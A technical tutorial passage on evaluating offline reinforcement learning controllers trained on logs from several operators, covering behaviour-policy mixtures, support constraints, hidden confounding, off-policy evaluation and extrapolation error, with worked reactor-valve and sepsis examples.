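# Evaluating offline reinforcement learning policies trained on mixed operator logs

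## What is being evaluated, and why the log alone cannot settle it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the program must work out a better way of acting using only a fixed set of recordings of how others acted. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point to health care as a natural use, because no clinician would let a partly trained program treat patients. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) makes the same point about chemical plants, where safety and cost rule out running a partly trained controller.

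Such places do have operator logs, which record situations, the actions people took in them, and what followed. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, describe plants whose start-ups and product changes have long depended on a few experts, many of whom are now retiring, and propose to recover some of that skill from the logs. A log usually comes from several people, or several automatic controllers with different settings, and they act differently in the same situation. This makes it a mixed operator log. An algorithm turns the log into a control policy, and somebody then has to decide whether the policy is good and whether it is safe.

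### States, actions, rewards and values

At each step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, the controller takes an action $a_t$, a reward $r_t$ arrives, and the system moves to a new state, partly by chance. In the process-plant version that Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, give, the state might be a temperature and a concentration, and the action a coolant flow or a valve position. (Engineers often minimise costs where computer scientists maximise rewards. Only the sign differs.)

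The thing to maximise is the return, a discounted sum of rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated polymerisation reactor with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a decision every 30 minutes. A reward five hours away is then multiplied by $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, and a reward a day away by less than 0.01. Damage that took a day to appear would therefore barely affect the return.

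A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The learned policy, which the algorithm trains from the log, is the one being evaluated. The behaviour policy, written $\beta(a \mid s)$ here, gives the probability of each action across all the logged operators combined. If one operator always opens a valve halfway and another always opens it fully, $\beta$ puts some probability on both actions, even though no operator acts that way. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) lets the behaviour policy depend on the whole history of a run and not only on the current state, which is surely closer to how people work.

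The last piece is the value function $Q(s,a)$, a learned estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the true values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',\, a' \sim \pi}\left[ Q^{\pi}(s',a') \right]$$

In this equation, an action's value is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does in the next state. Many training algorithms use the right-hand side as a target and adjust $Q$ until the two sides roughly match on the logged records. The log supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, but the learned policy chooses $a'$, which may be an action no operator ever took. The target then includes a value estimate that no record supports, and researchers call the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

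"Q-value" can also mean more than one thing. If the best available $a'$ replaces the average over $\pi$, $Q$ is the expected return from acting as well as possible after the first action. Chan and colleagues instead fit theirs directly to the returns in the log, so it estimates the return if the controller takes one action and the historical practice then resumes. An evaluator who receives a Q-value should ask which policy is followed after the first action.

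No version of $Q$ accounts for anything the engineers left out of the reward. The reward in the reactor study did not penalize moving the actuators, and some of the controllers earned high returns while changing the coolant temperature by several kelvin every half hour. Bloor and colleagues write safety as a separate condition, which requires that at every step the state stay inside an allowed region with probability at least $1-\delta$. They add that satisfying constraints only on average, a common formulation, is typically not enough for engineering systems. The evaluator therefore has to estimate both the return and the chance of leaving the allowed region, because a policy with a high return may still be unsafe.

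### Learning without acting

In online reinforcement learning, the policy collects its own data as it improves. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a poor reward and revises the estimate. Off-policy methods reuse old data, but most still collect new data during training. Offline learning collects no new data, and Levine and colleagues stress that nothing then corrects an over-optimistic value, so errors can build up over the rounds of training.

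Imitation learning is also closely related to offline reinforcement learning. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the operator's action from the state and ignores the rewards. A policy cloned from a mixed log reproduces the operators' mix of behaviour, including their weak habits. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, contrasts this with offline methods that can make use of mediocre data. Those methods use the rewards to work out which logged actions were worth taking. Durkin and colleagues want to beat the best run in the log by recombining pieces of different runs.

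A policy trained on operator logs can outperform the operators, at least in simulation. The best of the 100 logged start-ups in the reactor study scored 12,327, and the controller that Chan and colleagues recommend reached a median of 13,464 over 15 runs. But a policy can only improve on the operators by acting differently from them, and the log has the least data where it does.

### One valve and 10,000 decisions

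An invented case, small enough to work by hand, makes the difficulty concrete. A reactor has one coolant valve, and the log holds 10,000 decisions about how far to open it. Operator A made 70% of them and operator B the other 30%. In 9,900 of the decisions the reactor was in an ordinary state, and the return was 10 whichever of the logged actions the operator took. The remaining 100 came in a hot state:

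| Valve opening in the hot state | Times in the log | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 7 |
| 60% | 40 | 9 |
| 50% | 40 | 10 |
| Shut | 0 | −100 (not in the log) |

Coolant costs money, so wider valve openings earn slightly less. Nobody in the log shut the valve on a hot reactor. In this example, doing so would return −100, but an analyst can't learn that from the log. The analyst sees only three groups of returns, which are higher for narrower openings.

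### Support, and two ways of leaving it

The behaviour policy's support is the set of state-action pairs it produces with more than zero probability. *LASER* (2026) uses this definition and states the usual safeguard, the support constraint, which limits the learned policy to actions inside that support. In the hot state, the log provides evidence that openings of 50%, 60% and 80% are in the support.

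The definition of support is precise in theory but hard to apply to a finite log, because an action with a tiny but real probability may never appear, and the algorithm can learn almost nothing from an action that appears once. Ni and colleagues therefore count an action as supported only if its share of the logged actions in that state exceeds a small threshold, and they treat a state that was never logged as having no supported actions. Counting doesn't work for continuous actions, since it is unclear whether an opening of 52% is in the log if someone once chose 50%. Chan and colleagues instead call a step off-support if its average distance to the ten nearest training records is larger than 99% of the same distances on held-out runs. Both methods require someone to choose a cut-off, and the evaluator should know what it was.

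An action is out-of-distribution if it lies outside the support for the state in which the policy chooses it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025) emphasize this dependence on the state in *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL*. For example, operators may routinely shut a coolant valve when a reactor is cold but never when it is hot, so finding that action somewhere in the log does little to show that it is in-distribution for a hot reactor.

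An out-of-distribution state is a situation the log does not cover. A policy can reach one by taking an out-of-distribution action, but Zhou and colleagues note that this can also happen if the run starts in an unfamiliar state, if a familiar action leads to one by chance, or if the plant itself changes. Such a state may not look unusual. In the reactor study, the historical controllers kept a running sum of past temperature and concentration errors, which stopped changing during start-up because the controllers had hit their limits. Under a learned controller, the sum kept growing. The original value function used this sum as an input, so early in a run it received values that no logged start-up contained at that stage.

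Levine and colleagues point out that in standard value-learning methods, unfamiliar states cause harm only once the policy is running, because training uses only logged states. Unfamiliar actions cause harm already during training, because they enter the training targets through $a'$.

Once a policy runs, its mistakes can take it away from the logged states. Levine and colleagues cite a result for behaviour cloning which assumes that every logged state comes with the optimal action and that the clone errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on states like the logged ones. Even under these generous assumptions, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\varepsilon$, because a mistake at any step can lead to unfamiliar states where the policy keeps erring until the end. If the learner could collect correct actions in the states it reaches by itself, the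 bound would grow only as $H\varepsilon$. For a run of 200 steps, the length of the reactor start-ups, and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 40 mistakes against 0.2, leaving out a constant in each bound. These are worst cases, and many systems can recover from a mistake, though a hot reactor may not.

### The outcome nobody recorded

Each record in the log contains the outcome of the action the operator took, but not the outcome of any alternative. *contextual* (2018), which describes software for testing decision policies, calls this partial feedback: the logged rewards result from an earlier policy's choices, while the evaluator wants the rewards that different choices would have produced.

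A mixed log supplies some of the missing outcomes. If one operator opened the valve to 50% and another opened it to 80%, we can use the second operator's records to estimate what would have happened had the first chosen 80%, provided the two really faced the same situation. Differences in habit therefore help us compare actions, even though they make the operators harder to imitate.

The log has no outcomes to compare for the shut valve. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) states that the log contains no information about the reward of an action that the logging policy never chose. Collecting more of the same log does not help, because if operators A and B make another 90,000 decisions with the same habits, the count for the shut valve stays at zero.

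The zero is also ambiguous. Both operators may have known that shutting the valve would be a disaster, or they may never have considered it, even though it would have saved money. Ni and colleagues argue that actions outside the data are unresolved rather than inherently bad, and that a policy which can learn from later experience should keep some of them as options. This is a fair objection to treating every gap in a log as a danger sign, but it is much weaker where the first try can wreck the plant.

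The reactor study has a case much like the shut valve. Its data come from 100 simulated start-ups run by automatic controllers with randomly drawn settings, which stand in for the mixed operators. The coolant stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K in every start-up, although the equipment allowed 280 to 400 K. Chan and colleagues fitted a value function that predicts returns and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Its predictions explained about 98% of the variation in returns on five start-ups held out from training.

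Then they let a controller pick whichever action had the highest predicted return, with no penalty for uncertainty. The start-up failed in 13 of 15 runs. The controller drove the coolant to 400 K, about 56 K hotter than anything in the log, and the reactor went into thermal runaway. Its temperature peaked at 553 to 568 K, against a target of 350 K. With a penalty of three standard deviations, none of the 15 runs failed.

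The good fit on held-out data could not reveal the problem, because the held-out start-ups came from the same kind of controller and also contained no coolant at 400 K. A second type of value function fitted the held-out runs equally well. Without the penalty it failed in all 15 runs, but the reactor did not run away; instead, the polymer concentration settled well short of its target. The held-out score therefore predicted neither the failures nor their type. These results come from one simulator with a fixed starting state, in which only the measurement noise varied. The evidence that the penalty works is weaker than the evidence of failure without it, because the researchers chose the size of the penalty using the same noise sequences on which they report results.

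### Three kinds of evidence

Evaluators usually draw on three kinds of evidence, and they differ in what they observe.

- An **agreement score** measures how closely the learned policy's actions match the operators' actions in logged states.
- **Off-policy evaluation** estimates what the learned policy would earn from outcomes that followed other policies' actions, either by reweighting those outcomes with importance weights or by training a separate value function for the policy, as in fitted Q-evaluation.
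- A **closed-loop test** lets the policy act, in a simulator or on the real system, and observes the states and outcomes that its own actions bring about.

An agreement score can show that the policy would shut the valve where operators opened it, but not what would happen next. Off-policy evaluation estimates those outcomes, and *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) presents it as the natural next step after learning a policy offline, a way to check, also offline, whether the policy is good enough. It is most attractive where, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) notes, a controlled trial of the new policy would be impractical or unethical. But it still relies on the log, which contains no −100.

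Of the three, only a closed-loop test can incur the −100, and it requires a real or simulated reactor. Durkin and colleagues designed their method for plants that have neither a first-principles model nor a high-fidelity simulator. Chan and colleagues could observe 13 failed start-ups because they used a simulated reactor.

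## Examining the logs: who acted, what they knew and what is missing

Mistakes in the log carry over into every later check, so the evaluator looks for them first. Some are clerical errors that show up as conflicts between two columns. Others are omissions that the data don't reveal, such as a symptom that only the bedside nurse noticed, so the evaluator has to ask the staff involved.

### Who or what moved the valve

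The action in a row of the log may have come from an operator, a controller or an interlock. An interlock is an automatic safety device that overrides both the operator and the controller, forcing equipment into a safe position when a measurement crosses a limit. Durkin and colleagues partly allow for this when they describe the behaviour policy behind plant data as any combination of manual operation and supervisory control.

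The most dangerous error occurs when the log records the action someone requested but the equipment did something else. Suppose operator B once asked to shut the coolant valve on the hot reactor from the earlier example, and an interlock held it at 50%. A log of requests would then contain the row "hot, shut, return 10". Shutting the valve would really have returned −100, but the log shows it with the best return in the table, so an algorithm that stays within the support may choose it.

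A log of executed actions avoids this error but can attribute automatic actions to the operator. If an interlock opened the valve and the row lists the operator's name, the evaluator will credit the operator with the rescue and overestimate how well people handle hot reactors.

The evaluator can usually find such rows with a few plots, by comparing the commanded valve position with the measured one and looking for temperatures that fail to rise after a valve supposedly closed. An action that every operator takes at exactly the same temperature probably came from an interlock, since people are rarely that consistent.

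Identities and units need checking too. Each row of Durkin and colleagues' simulated reactor log holds a run number, the time, the states, the control errors, two actions and the reward, but not the randomly drawn controller settings, so only the run number separates one controller from another. On a real plant the shift may change in the middle of a run, and then the run number is not enough to identify the operator. The log also stores actions on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper gives the coolant range as 280 to 400 K in one place and 300 to 355 K in another. A logged 0.5 means 340 K on the wider range and 327.5 K on the narrower one. Anyone using the log needs to check the released code, which presumably shows which range is right.

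### One behaviour policy made of several

Once the evaluator knows who acted, the behaviour policy can be written as a mixture:

$$\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_i \alpha_i(s)\, \beta_i(a \mid s)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is operator $i$'s own policy, and $\alpha_i(s)$ is the probability that operator $i$ was in charge when the system was in state $s$. The weights $\alpha_i(s)$ add up to 1 in every state but vary between states, partly because supervisors give the hard cases to experienced staff, and partly because operators' own actions affect which states they encounter. For example, an operator who cools early seldom sees a hot reactor.

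In the valve example, suppose B is the experienced operator and made 80 of the 100 decisions in the hot state:

| Operator | All decisions | Hot-state decisions | 80% open | 60% open | 50% open | Shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3,000 | 80 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Pooled | 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

B's weight in the hot state is 0.8, and B chose the 50% opening half the time, so the mixture gives that opening a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which matches the 40 records in 100. An analyst who used B's overall share of 0.3 would get 0.15. This error would distort the importance weight, which is the learned policy's probability of the logged action divided by that of the behaviour policy $\beta$. If the learned policy always opens the valve to 50%, each matching record should get a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5, but the analyst would give it 1/0.15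 ≈ 6.7. The evaluator can catch this error by rebuilding $\beta$ from the fitted weights and comparing it with the raw counts in each region of the state space.

The formula applies to single decisions, but one operator usually controls a whole run. Suppose operators A and B each handle half the runs, and A always uses one valve opening and B another. The probability that a ten-step run uses A's opening throughout is 1/2, but multiplying the pooled probability of 1/2 per step over ten steps gives 1/1,024. An evaluator can see the error by sampling runs from the pooled policy, because these runs switch between the operators' habits far more often than the logged runs do. Ni and colleagues avoid the problem with a behaviour policy that depends on the run's history, since the first few actions reveal which operator is in control.

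### Estimating each operator's habits

If there are only a few states, the evaluator can estimate $\beta$ by counting. Otherwise, the evaluator has to fit models that predict the action from the state, one for the pooled log and one for each operator. These models also have to be calibrated. For example, among held-out decisions where a model gave an action a probability of 20%, operators should have taken that action about 20% of the time.

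Accuracy is a poor test of a behavior model's probabilities. If clinicians order a certain blood test in 2% of hours, a model that always gives an order a 2% probability will never predict one, and will be right 98% of the time. But if they order the test in 20% of hours for the sickest patients, the importance weights on those orders will be ten times too large.

Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, suspect that a badly estimated behaviour policy affected the evaluation in a study of blood-test ordering. A policy that ordered tests at random, with a probability of 1%, was rated as gaining more information than the clinicians, who ordered tests more often. They do not show that the estimate caused this result, but the result is odd enough to support their advice to validate the estimate before using it.

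A pooled estimate can be perfectly calibrated without matching any operator's behavior. In the hot state, the pooled probability of an 80% opening is correctly estimated at 0.2, although A always chooses it and B never does. Calibration plots therefore need to be separate for each operator and region. Rare actions deserve the most attention because $\beta$ is in the denominator of the weight, so a small error in $\beta$ changes the weight most when $\beta$ is small.

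Sometimes the recorded state barely predicts the action. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) tried to predict doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Even with records of 33,779 patients, the fit was poor, especially for fluids and for doses several hours ahead. A poor fit alone doesn't show whether the clinicians had different habits, which would help an evaluator compare treatments, or were responding to things the records omit, which would bias the comparison.

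### Counting what each operator covered

The hot reactor table is a small coverage table. One used in practice has a row for each operator in each region of the state space, with regions that plant staff would recognize, such as "above the alarm temperature".

In the example, pooling the logs widened the support to three valve openings. But B supplied both of the narrower openings, which are the risky ones when a reactor is hot, so comparing 80% with 50% also compares A with B. If B stands at the panel and opens the valve wider at the first sign of trouble, the return of 10 came from both the 50% opening and B's attention afterward. A learned policy that copies the opening without that attention may do much worse.

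The evaluator should check whether any column of the table comes entirely from one operator, because the pooled row hides this. The evaluator should also count runs, not just decisions, since 40 decisions from two start-ups are much weaker evidence than 40 decisions from 40 start-ups.

Even a well-filled table may be of little use. Park and colleagues trained 81 models to predict how three measures of illness would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours, some with the treatment doses as inputs and some without. Including the doses hardly improved the predictions, and shuffling them among patients hardly made the predictions worse. The doses varied, but the models couldn't detect resulting differences in outcome. Park and colleagues concede that a better model might have made better use of the doses, and that filling in missing measurements may have made the records look more consistent than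 they were. I would still expect any evaluator to want an explanation if somebody trained a policy on such a log and claimed a large benefit from changing the doses.

### What the operators saw

Operators often act on information that is missing from the logs. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of clinicians, whose impressions from seeing and talking to patients seldom reach the electronic record. If the missing information also affects the outcome, it causes hidden confounding, which can make the right action look harmful.

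An invented case shows how. The records of 600 patients look identical, but the clinicians can see that half are severely ill, and they treat those patients more often:

| Severity (not in the log) | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 95 (95%) | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| Severe | 200 | 120 (60%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All, as logged | 300 | 215 (72%) | 300 | 230 (77%) |

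Treatment helps both groups. Treating everyone would save 77.5% of the patients, compared with 70% if nobody were treated. But the log contains only the bottom row, where treated patients die more often. A larger log would produce the same wrong estimate with a narrower confidence interval.

The missing variable can also be someone else's action. Riachi and colleagues point out that neither the states nor the actions in the blood-test study included the treatments. Clinicians test very sick patients often, and those patients tend to stay sick for a while, so frequent testing looks bad.

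Hidden confounding can bias the evaluation as well as the training. Riachi and colleagues describe an experiment by Oberst and Sontag (2019), who simulated sepsis patients and then hid their glucose levels and diabetes status. Two standard methods estimated a high value for the resulting policy, but it did badly when run in the simulator. For one patient with dangerously low glucose and otherwise normal vital signs, the policy recommended stopping treatment.

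No test on the log alone can rule out a hidden influence. The evaluator can ask operators what they look at before they act, and be suspicious when an established treatment seems to do harm. Beyond that, the usual approach is a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong the hidden influence would have to be to change the conclusion.

Namkoong and colleagues limit that influence with a number $\Gamma \geq 1$. For any two actions $a$ and $a'$, any two values $u$ and $u'$ of the hidden information, and the same recorded history $h$, they assume

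$$\frac{\beta(a \mid h,u)}{\beta(a' \mid h,u)} \cdot \frac{\beta(a' \mid h,u')}{\beta(a \mid h,u')} \leq \Gamma$$

With $\Gamma = 1$, the hidden information has no effect on the choice. In the invented case, the odds of treatment are 2 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 2 for mild ones, so $\Gamma$ is 4. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) instead compares the odds given the hidden information with the average odds in the log. The average odds here are 1 to 1, so $\Gamma$ under that definition is 2. Anyone comparing values of $\Gamma$ between papers needs to know which definition each one uses.

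With Kallus and Zhou's definition and a single decision, the bounds can be computed by hand. If $\Gamma$ is 2, each patient's chance of treatment was between 1/3 and 2/3, so each treated patient represents between 1.5 and 3 patients. The 85 treated patients who died then represent between 127.5 and 255 of the 600. If everyone were treated, survival would therefore be between 57.5% and 78.75%. The same calculation for treating nobody gives 65% to 82.5%. Because the ranges overlap, we cannot tell from the log which is better.

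A much weaker influence could also account for the apparent harm. Suppose treatment did nothing, 155 of the 600 patients would have died either way, and clinicians happened to treat 85 of those 155. The log would be the same. Clinicians would only have had to treat 55% of those 155 patients instead of 50%, which corresponds to a $\Gamma$ of about 1.2.

Bias from a hidden factor can grow with each repeated decision. Namkoong and colleagues construct a case in which the actions have no effect, and one hidden factor determines both the outcome and which action the operator tends to take. With $\Gamma = 4$, an operator takes action 1 with probability 2/3 when the outcome will be good and 1/3 when it will be bad. Among runs that use action 1 throughout, good outcomes outnumber bad ones by $2^5$, or 32 to 1, after five steps and by 1,024 to 1 after ten. From the five-step runs, an evaluator would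 estimate that always taking action 1 succeeds 97% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

Namkoong and colleagues therefore derive useful bounds only for cases where hidden information affects one known decision. They argue that this is plausible when an expert makes an initial judgement and the staff then follow a protocol. In a simulation of sepsis with at most five decisions, they compared giving antibiotics at admission with withholding them. They generated the data with $\Gamma = 5$, and their bounds still ranked antibiotics higher for assumed values of $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which scales the weighted returns by $\Gamma$, stopped separating the two policies at 1.75. These results depend on the simulation satisfying the one-decision assumption. The researchers also found that beyond about ten steps, too few logged runs resembled the policy under evaluation.

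Kallus and Zhou study processes that run indefinitely. They allow hidden information to affect every decision, provided that past actions don't influence it. This condition allows for a patient's unrecorded income or weather that changes independently at each step, but not for fouling that builds up inside a reactor because of how operators ran it. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) later developed worst-case bounds for runs of fixed length, with hidden factors drawn anew in each period. Long runs remain difficult. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes bounds that allow confounding at every decision as uninformative for any realistic $\Gamma$ beyond a handful of periods.

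*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests trusting the estimate when the range is narrow and collecting data on the missing variable when it is wide. That advice is sound only if $\Gamma$ is large enough, and $\Gamma$ cannot be determined from the log. Namkoong and colleagues recommend setting it with the people who made the decisions. The evaluator can also hide a recorded variable that operators certainly used and measure how much it shifted the odds of their actions. This gives a rough idea of how much a missing variable of similar importance could shift those odds.

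### Splitting the log

The evaluator needs held-out data to check the behaviour model, and later the value function. Holding out random rows doesn't work, because neighbouring rows of a run are nearly identical. Durkin and colleagues' reactor log has 20,000 rows but only 100 runs. If an analyst holds out a random 10% of the rows, about 99% of them will still have a row from 30 minutes earlier or later in the training set, so a model can score well by memorising the runs.

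*NeoRL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a set of benchmark tasks meant to resemble industrial practice, gives a more extreme example. A power network with one control action every five minutes produces about 105,000 rows a year, but only 52 runs if each run lasts a week.

Each run should therefore go entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. Holding out all of one operator's runs tests whether the model works for someone whose habits it has not seen, and holding out the latest months tests whether it still works after changes in equipment and procedure. If the score drops when the analyst splits by run instead of by row, that suggests leakage. A further drop on an unseen operator suggests that the model has learned the habits of particular operators, and a drop on the latest months suggests that the plant or the practice has changed.

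Qin and colleagues split their benchmark data by operator. For each skill level, they took four policies with similar returns, used three to generate the training data and kept the fourth for the test data. Real operators differ in skill as well as habit, so a plant's log would be a harder test.

### What algorithms make of a mixed log

Much of the evidence on learning from mixed data comes from D4RL, a widely used collection of simulated tasks and datasets. Qin and colleagues say that some of its datasets combine a mediocre policy's data with an expert's, or with everything a policy did while it was learning. The data from the learning period include many random actions, which few plants would allow, so they cover a far wider range of actions than an operator log would. On their own narrower datasets, Qin and colleagues found that some offline algorithms did no better than behaviour cloning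 or the policy that produced the data.

Operators also differ more in some states than in others. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, observe that nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but their behaviour varies widely when they merge onto a motorway. Many offline algorithms penalise departures from the logged actions equally strongly in every state. Singh and colleagues tested this approach in a maze where the logged policies moved carefully through narrow corridors and wandered in wide rooms. Two standard algorithms copied the wandering and never reached the goal when the penalty was strong, and hit the corridor walls when it was weak. A method that varied the strength of the constraint by state succeeded 80% of the time.

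Singh and colleagues also report that the D4RL tasks they examined lack this unevenness, so good results on those tasks may not carry over to a log from many operators. The spread of actions in each region is worth plotting alongside the coverage table. Where all the operators agree, they may be following a safety rule, and a learned policy that departs from it needs a good explanation.

The proportions of good and bad runs matter too. Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, found that when poor runs dominate a log, leading algorithms barely improve on its average return, because staying close to the data mostly means copying poor actions. They measure the imbalance by averaging the squared distance above the mean return, counting runs below the mean as zero. A high value means the log contains a few runs far better than the rest. If 95 runs return 10 and 5 return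 50, the mean is 12 and the measure is 72.2. With the proportions reversed, the measure falls to 3.8. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2023) reports that a standard algorithm's performance in a simulated maze fell sharply as the log covered the states less evenly.

Hong and colleagues give more weight to data from better behaviour, while requiring that the reweighted data could have come from a single policy. This improved results across 72 imbalanced datasets. In an operator log, though, the best runs may simply have been the easiest. Riachi and colleagues warn that keeping only patients with good outcomes may leave mostly the milder cases. An evaluator can compare the starting states of the heavily weighted runs with those of the rest, but this will not reveal unrecorded differences in severity.

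*LASER* (2026) treats the support constraint as the usual safeguard, and Singh and colleagues' method approximates it. Durkin and colleagues (2025) report that in two simulated plants their controller's average reward exceeded that of the best logged run. Their logs were only mildly mixed. In the reactor, every run used the same type of controller, with its settings scaled by random factors between 0.3 and 1. Human operators can differ in what they pay attention to and when they intervene, which scaling a controller's settings does not reproduce.

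## How a learned value function misjudges actions nobody took

A trained value function assigns a value to every action, including actions no operator took. The log has no outcomes against which to check the values of those untried actions, and a policy that picks the highest-valued action will often pick one of them.

### A straight line through three points

In the hot state of the valve example, openings of 50%, 60% and 80% returned 10, 9 and 7. If $x$ is the opening in per cent, a straight line fits all three exactly:

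$$Q(\text{hot}, x) = 15 - 0.1x$$

The line fits all 100 hot-state records exactly. Across valve settings from 0 to 100, it is highest at 0, so a policy that maximises it shuts the valve. The predicted return for doing so is 15, but the true return is −100.

A more flexible model does not solve this. Consider the curve

$$Q(\text{hot}, x) = 15 - 0.1x + 0.00048\,(x-50)(x-60)(x-80)$$

The curve passes through the same three points, because the added term is zero at each of them. It gives about −100 for a shut valve, which happens to be right, and about 24 for a fully open one, which would really return 5 if the cost of coolant keeps rising at the same rate. Nobody tried either setting. The line and the curve fit the log equally well, and both give their highest value to an action with no records.

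The error also spreads to earlier states. Suppose an action in a warm state leads to the hot state and gives a reward of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the training target for that action is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. The target would be 9 if it were based on the best logged valve opening, and −90 if it were based on the true result of shutting the valve. One step earlier, the inflated target is 12.15. Even if the log covers these earlier states well, the policy will still steer the reactor towards the hot state, because the value function overestimates the return from there.

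### Why maximising finds the errors and training spreads them

Even if estimates for unlogged actions are right on average, the highest of them tends to be too high. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 10, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will be about 13.1 on average. With a hundred such actions it will be about 15, so the overestimate grows as the search covers more actions.

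Most value-learning algorithms then train on these overestimates through bootstrapping, which means computing the training target from the value function's own estimates. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, who coined the term extrapolation error, derive how it accumulates when states and actions are few enough to list. In simplified notation:

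$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\left[\epsilon(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\Delta(s,a)$ is the error caused by differences between the logged and real consequences of $a$. Even if $\Delta(s,a)$ is zero, the value estimate for $(s,a)$ includes the discounted error in the estimated value of the policy's next action.

With a neural network, the inherited error can grow with every round of training, because changing the estimate for one action also shifts the estimates for others. Suppose that raising a logged estimate by 1 raises the unlogged estimate in its own target by 1.2. Each round then multiplies the error by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and after 50 rounds it is 47 times as large. Offline training adds no new records that could interrupt this growth, since every round uses the same 100 hot-state records.

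### Experiments on simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues also gave an early, clear demonstration of the problem. They used DDPG, which trains two networks together. The critic is the value function, and the actor is a policy that learns to output the action the critic rates highest. The task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop, and each log held a million steps.

In one experiment, two copies of the algorithm trained side by side on identical records, but only one controlled the robot and produced those records. The other copy did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the controlling copy's stayed stable. The two differed only in their starting policies and in whose actions the log contained.

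Neither varied actions nor skilled operators guarantee a usable value function. To cover more of the possible actions, the researchers also tried a log with a lot of random variation, but the estimates were still unstable. On a log from a trained expert, the algorithm failed to learn the task because the critic overestimated the value of actions the expert would not have taken, and the algorithm soon drifted towards them. Plain behaviour cloning did best on that log.

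In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured how far the actor drifts. They used a cloned policy to define a region containing about 95% of its actions, and trained three policies from the same starting point. After training, 6.8% of the cloned policy's actions fell outside the region, compared with 16.8% for a policy that maximised the critic while staying near the data and 31.3% for one that imitated logged actions, weighted by the critic's ratings. The critic tended to rate the outside actions higher, as expected if its errors were pulling the actor away. However, some actions outside the region may still be in the logs, because a policy that reweights logged actions can leave the region by favouring rare ones.

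How strongly a policy is penalised for departing from the logged actions greatly affects its performance. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) studied TD3+BC, which maximises the critic's value minus a penalty on the squared distance from the logged action, and varied the penalty's weight on nine simulated locomotion tasks. The average score was 66.6 in the range with the strongest penalties, 41.9 in the middle range and 19.3 in the weakest.

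Critic errors can stay hidden until a policy begins to act. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) study the sudden drop in performance that often occurs when a policy trained offline continues learning online. They generated increasingly large logs with a policy that succeeded 70% of the time, and the drop persisted even when the log was large enough to learn an optimal policy. They attribute the drop mainly to low-reward regions between the offline and online solutions, so extrapolation error is probably not the whole cause. Still, a larger log of the same kind does not necessarily make the critic trustworthy.

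### Restricting the choice to logged actions

Batch-constrained Q-learning, Fujimoto and colleagues' own remedy, limits the maximisation to actions that the log $\mathcal{D}$ contains for the next state:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')$$

In the valve example the maximum is now 10, and the warm state's target is the correct 9. They prove that, for a system without chance outcomes and a log of complete runs, the resulting policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any logged state. The proof doesn't extend to a finite log of a system with chance outcomes, where one lucky record can make a poor action look best.

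With continuous actions there are too few exact matches, so a generative model $G$ proposes $n$ likely actions, a further network $\xi$ shifts each by at most $\Phi$, and the policy takes the candidate with the highest value:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a_i + \xi(s,a_i)} Q\big(s,\, a_i + \xi(s,a_i)\big), \qquad a_i \sim G(s),\quad i = 1,\dots,n$$

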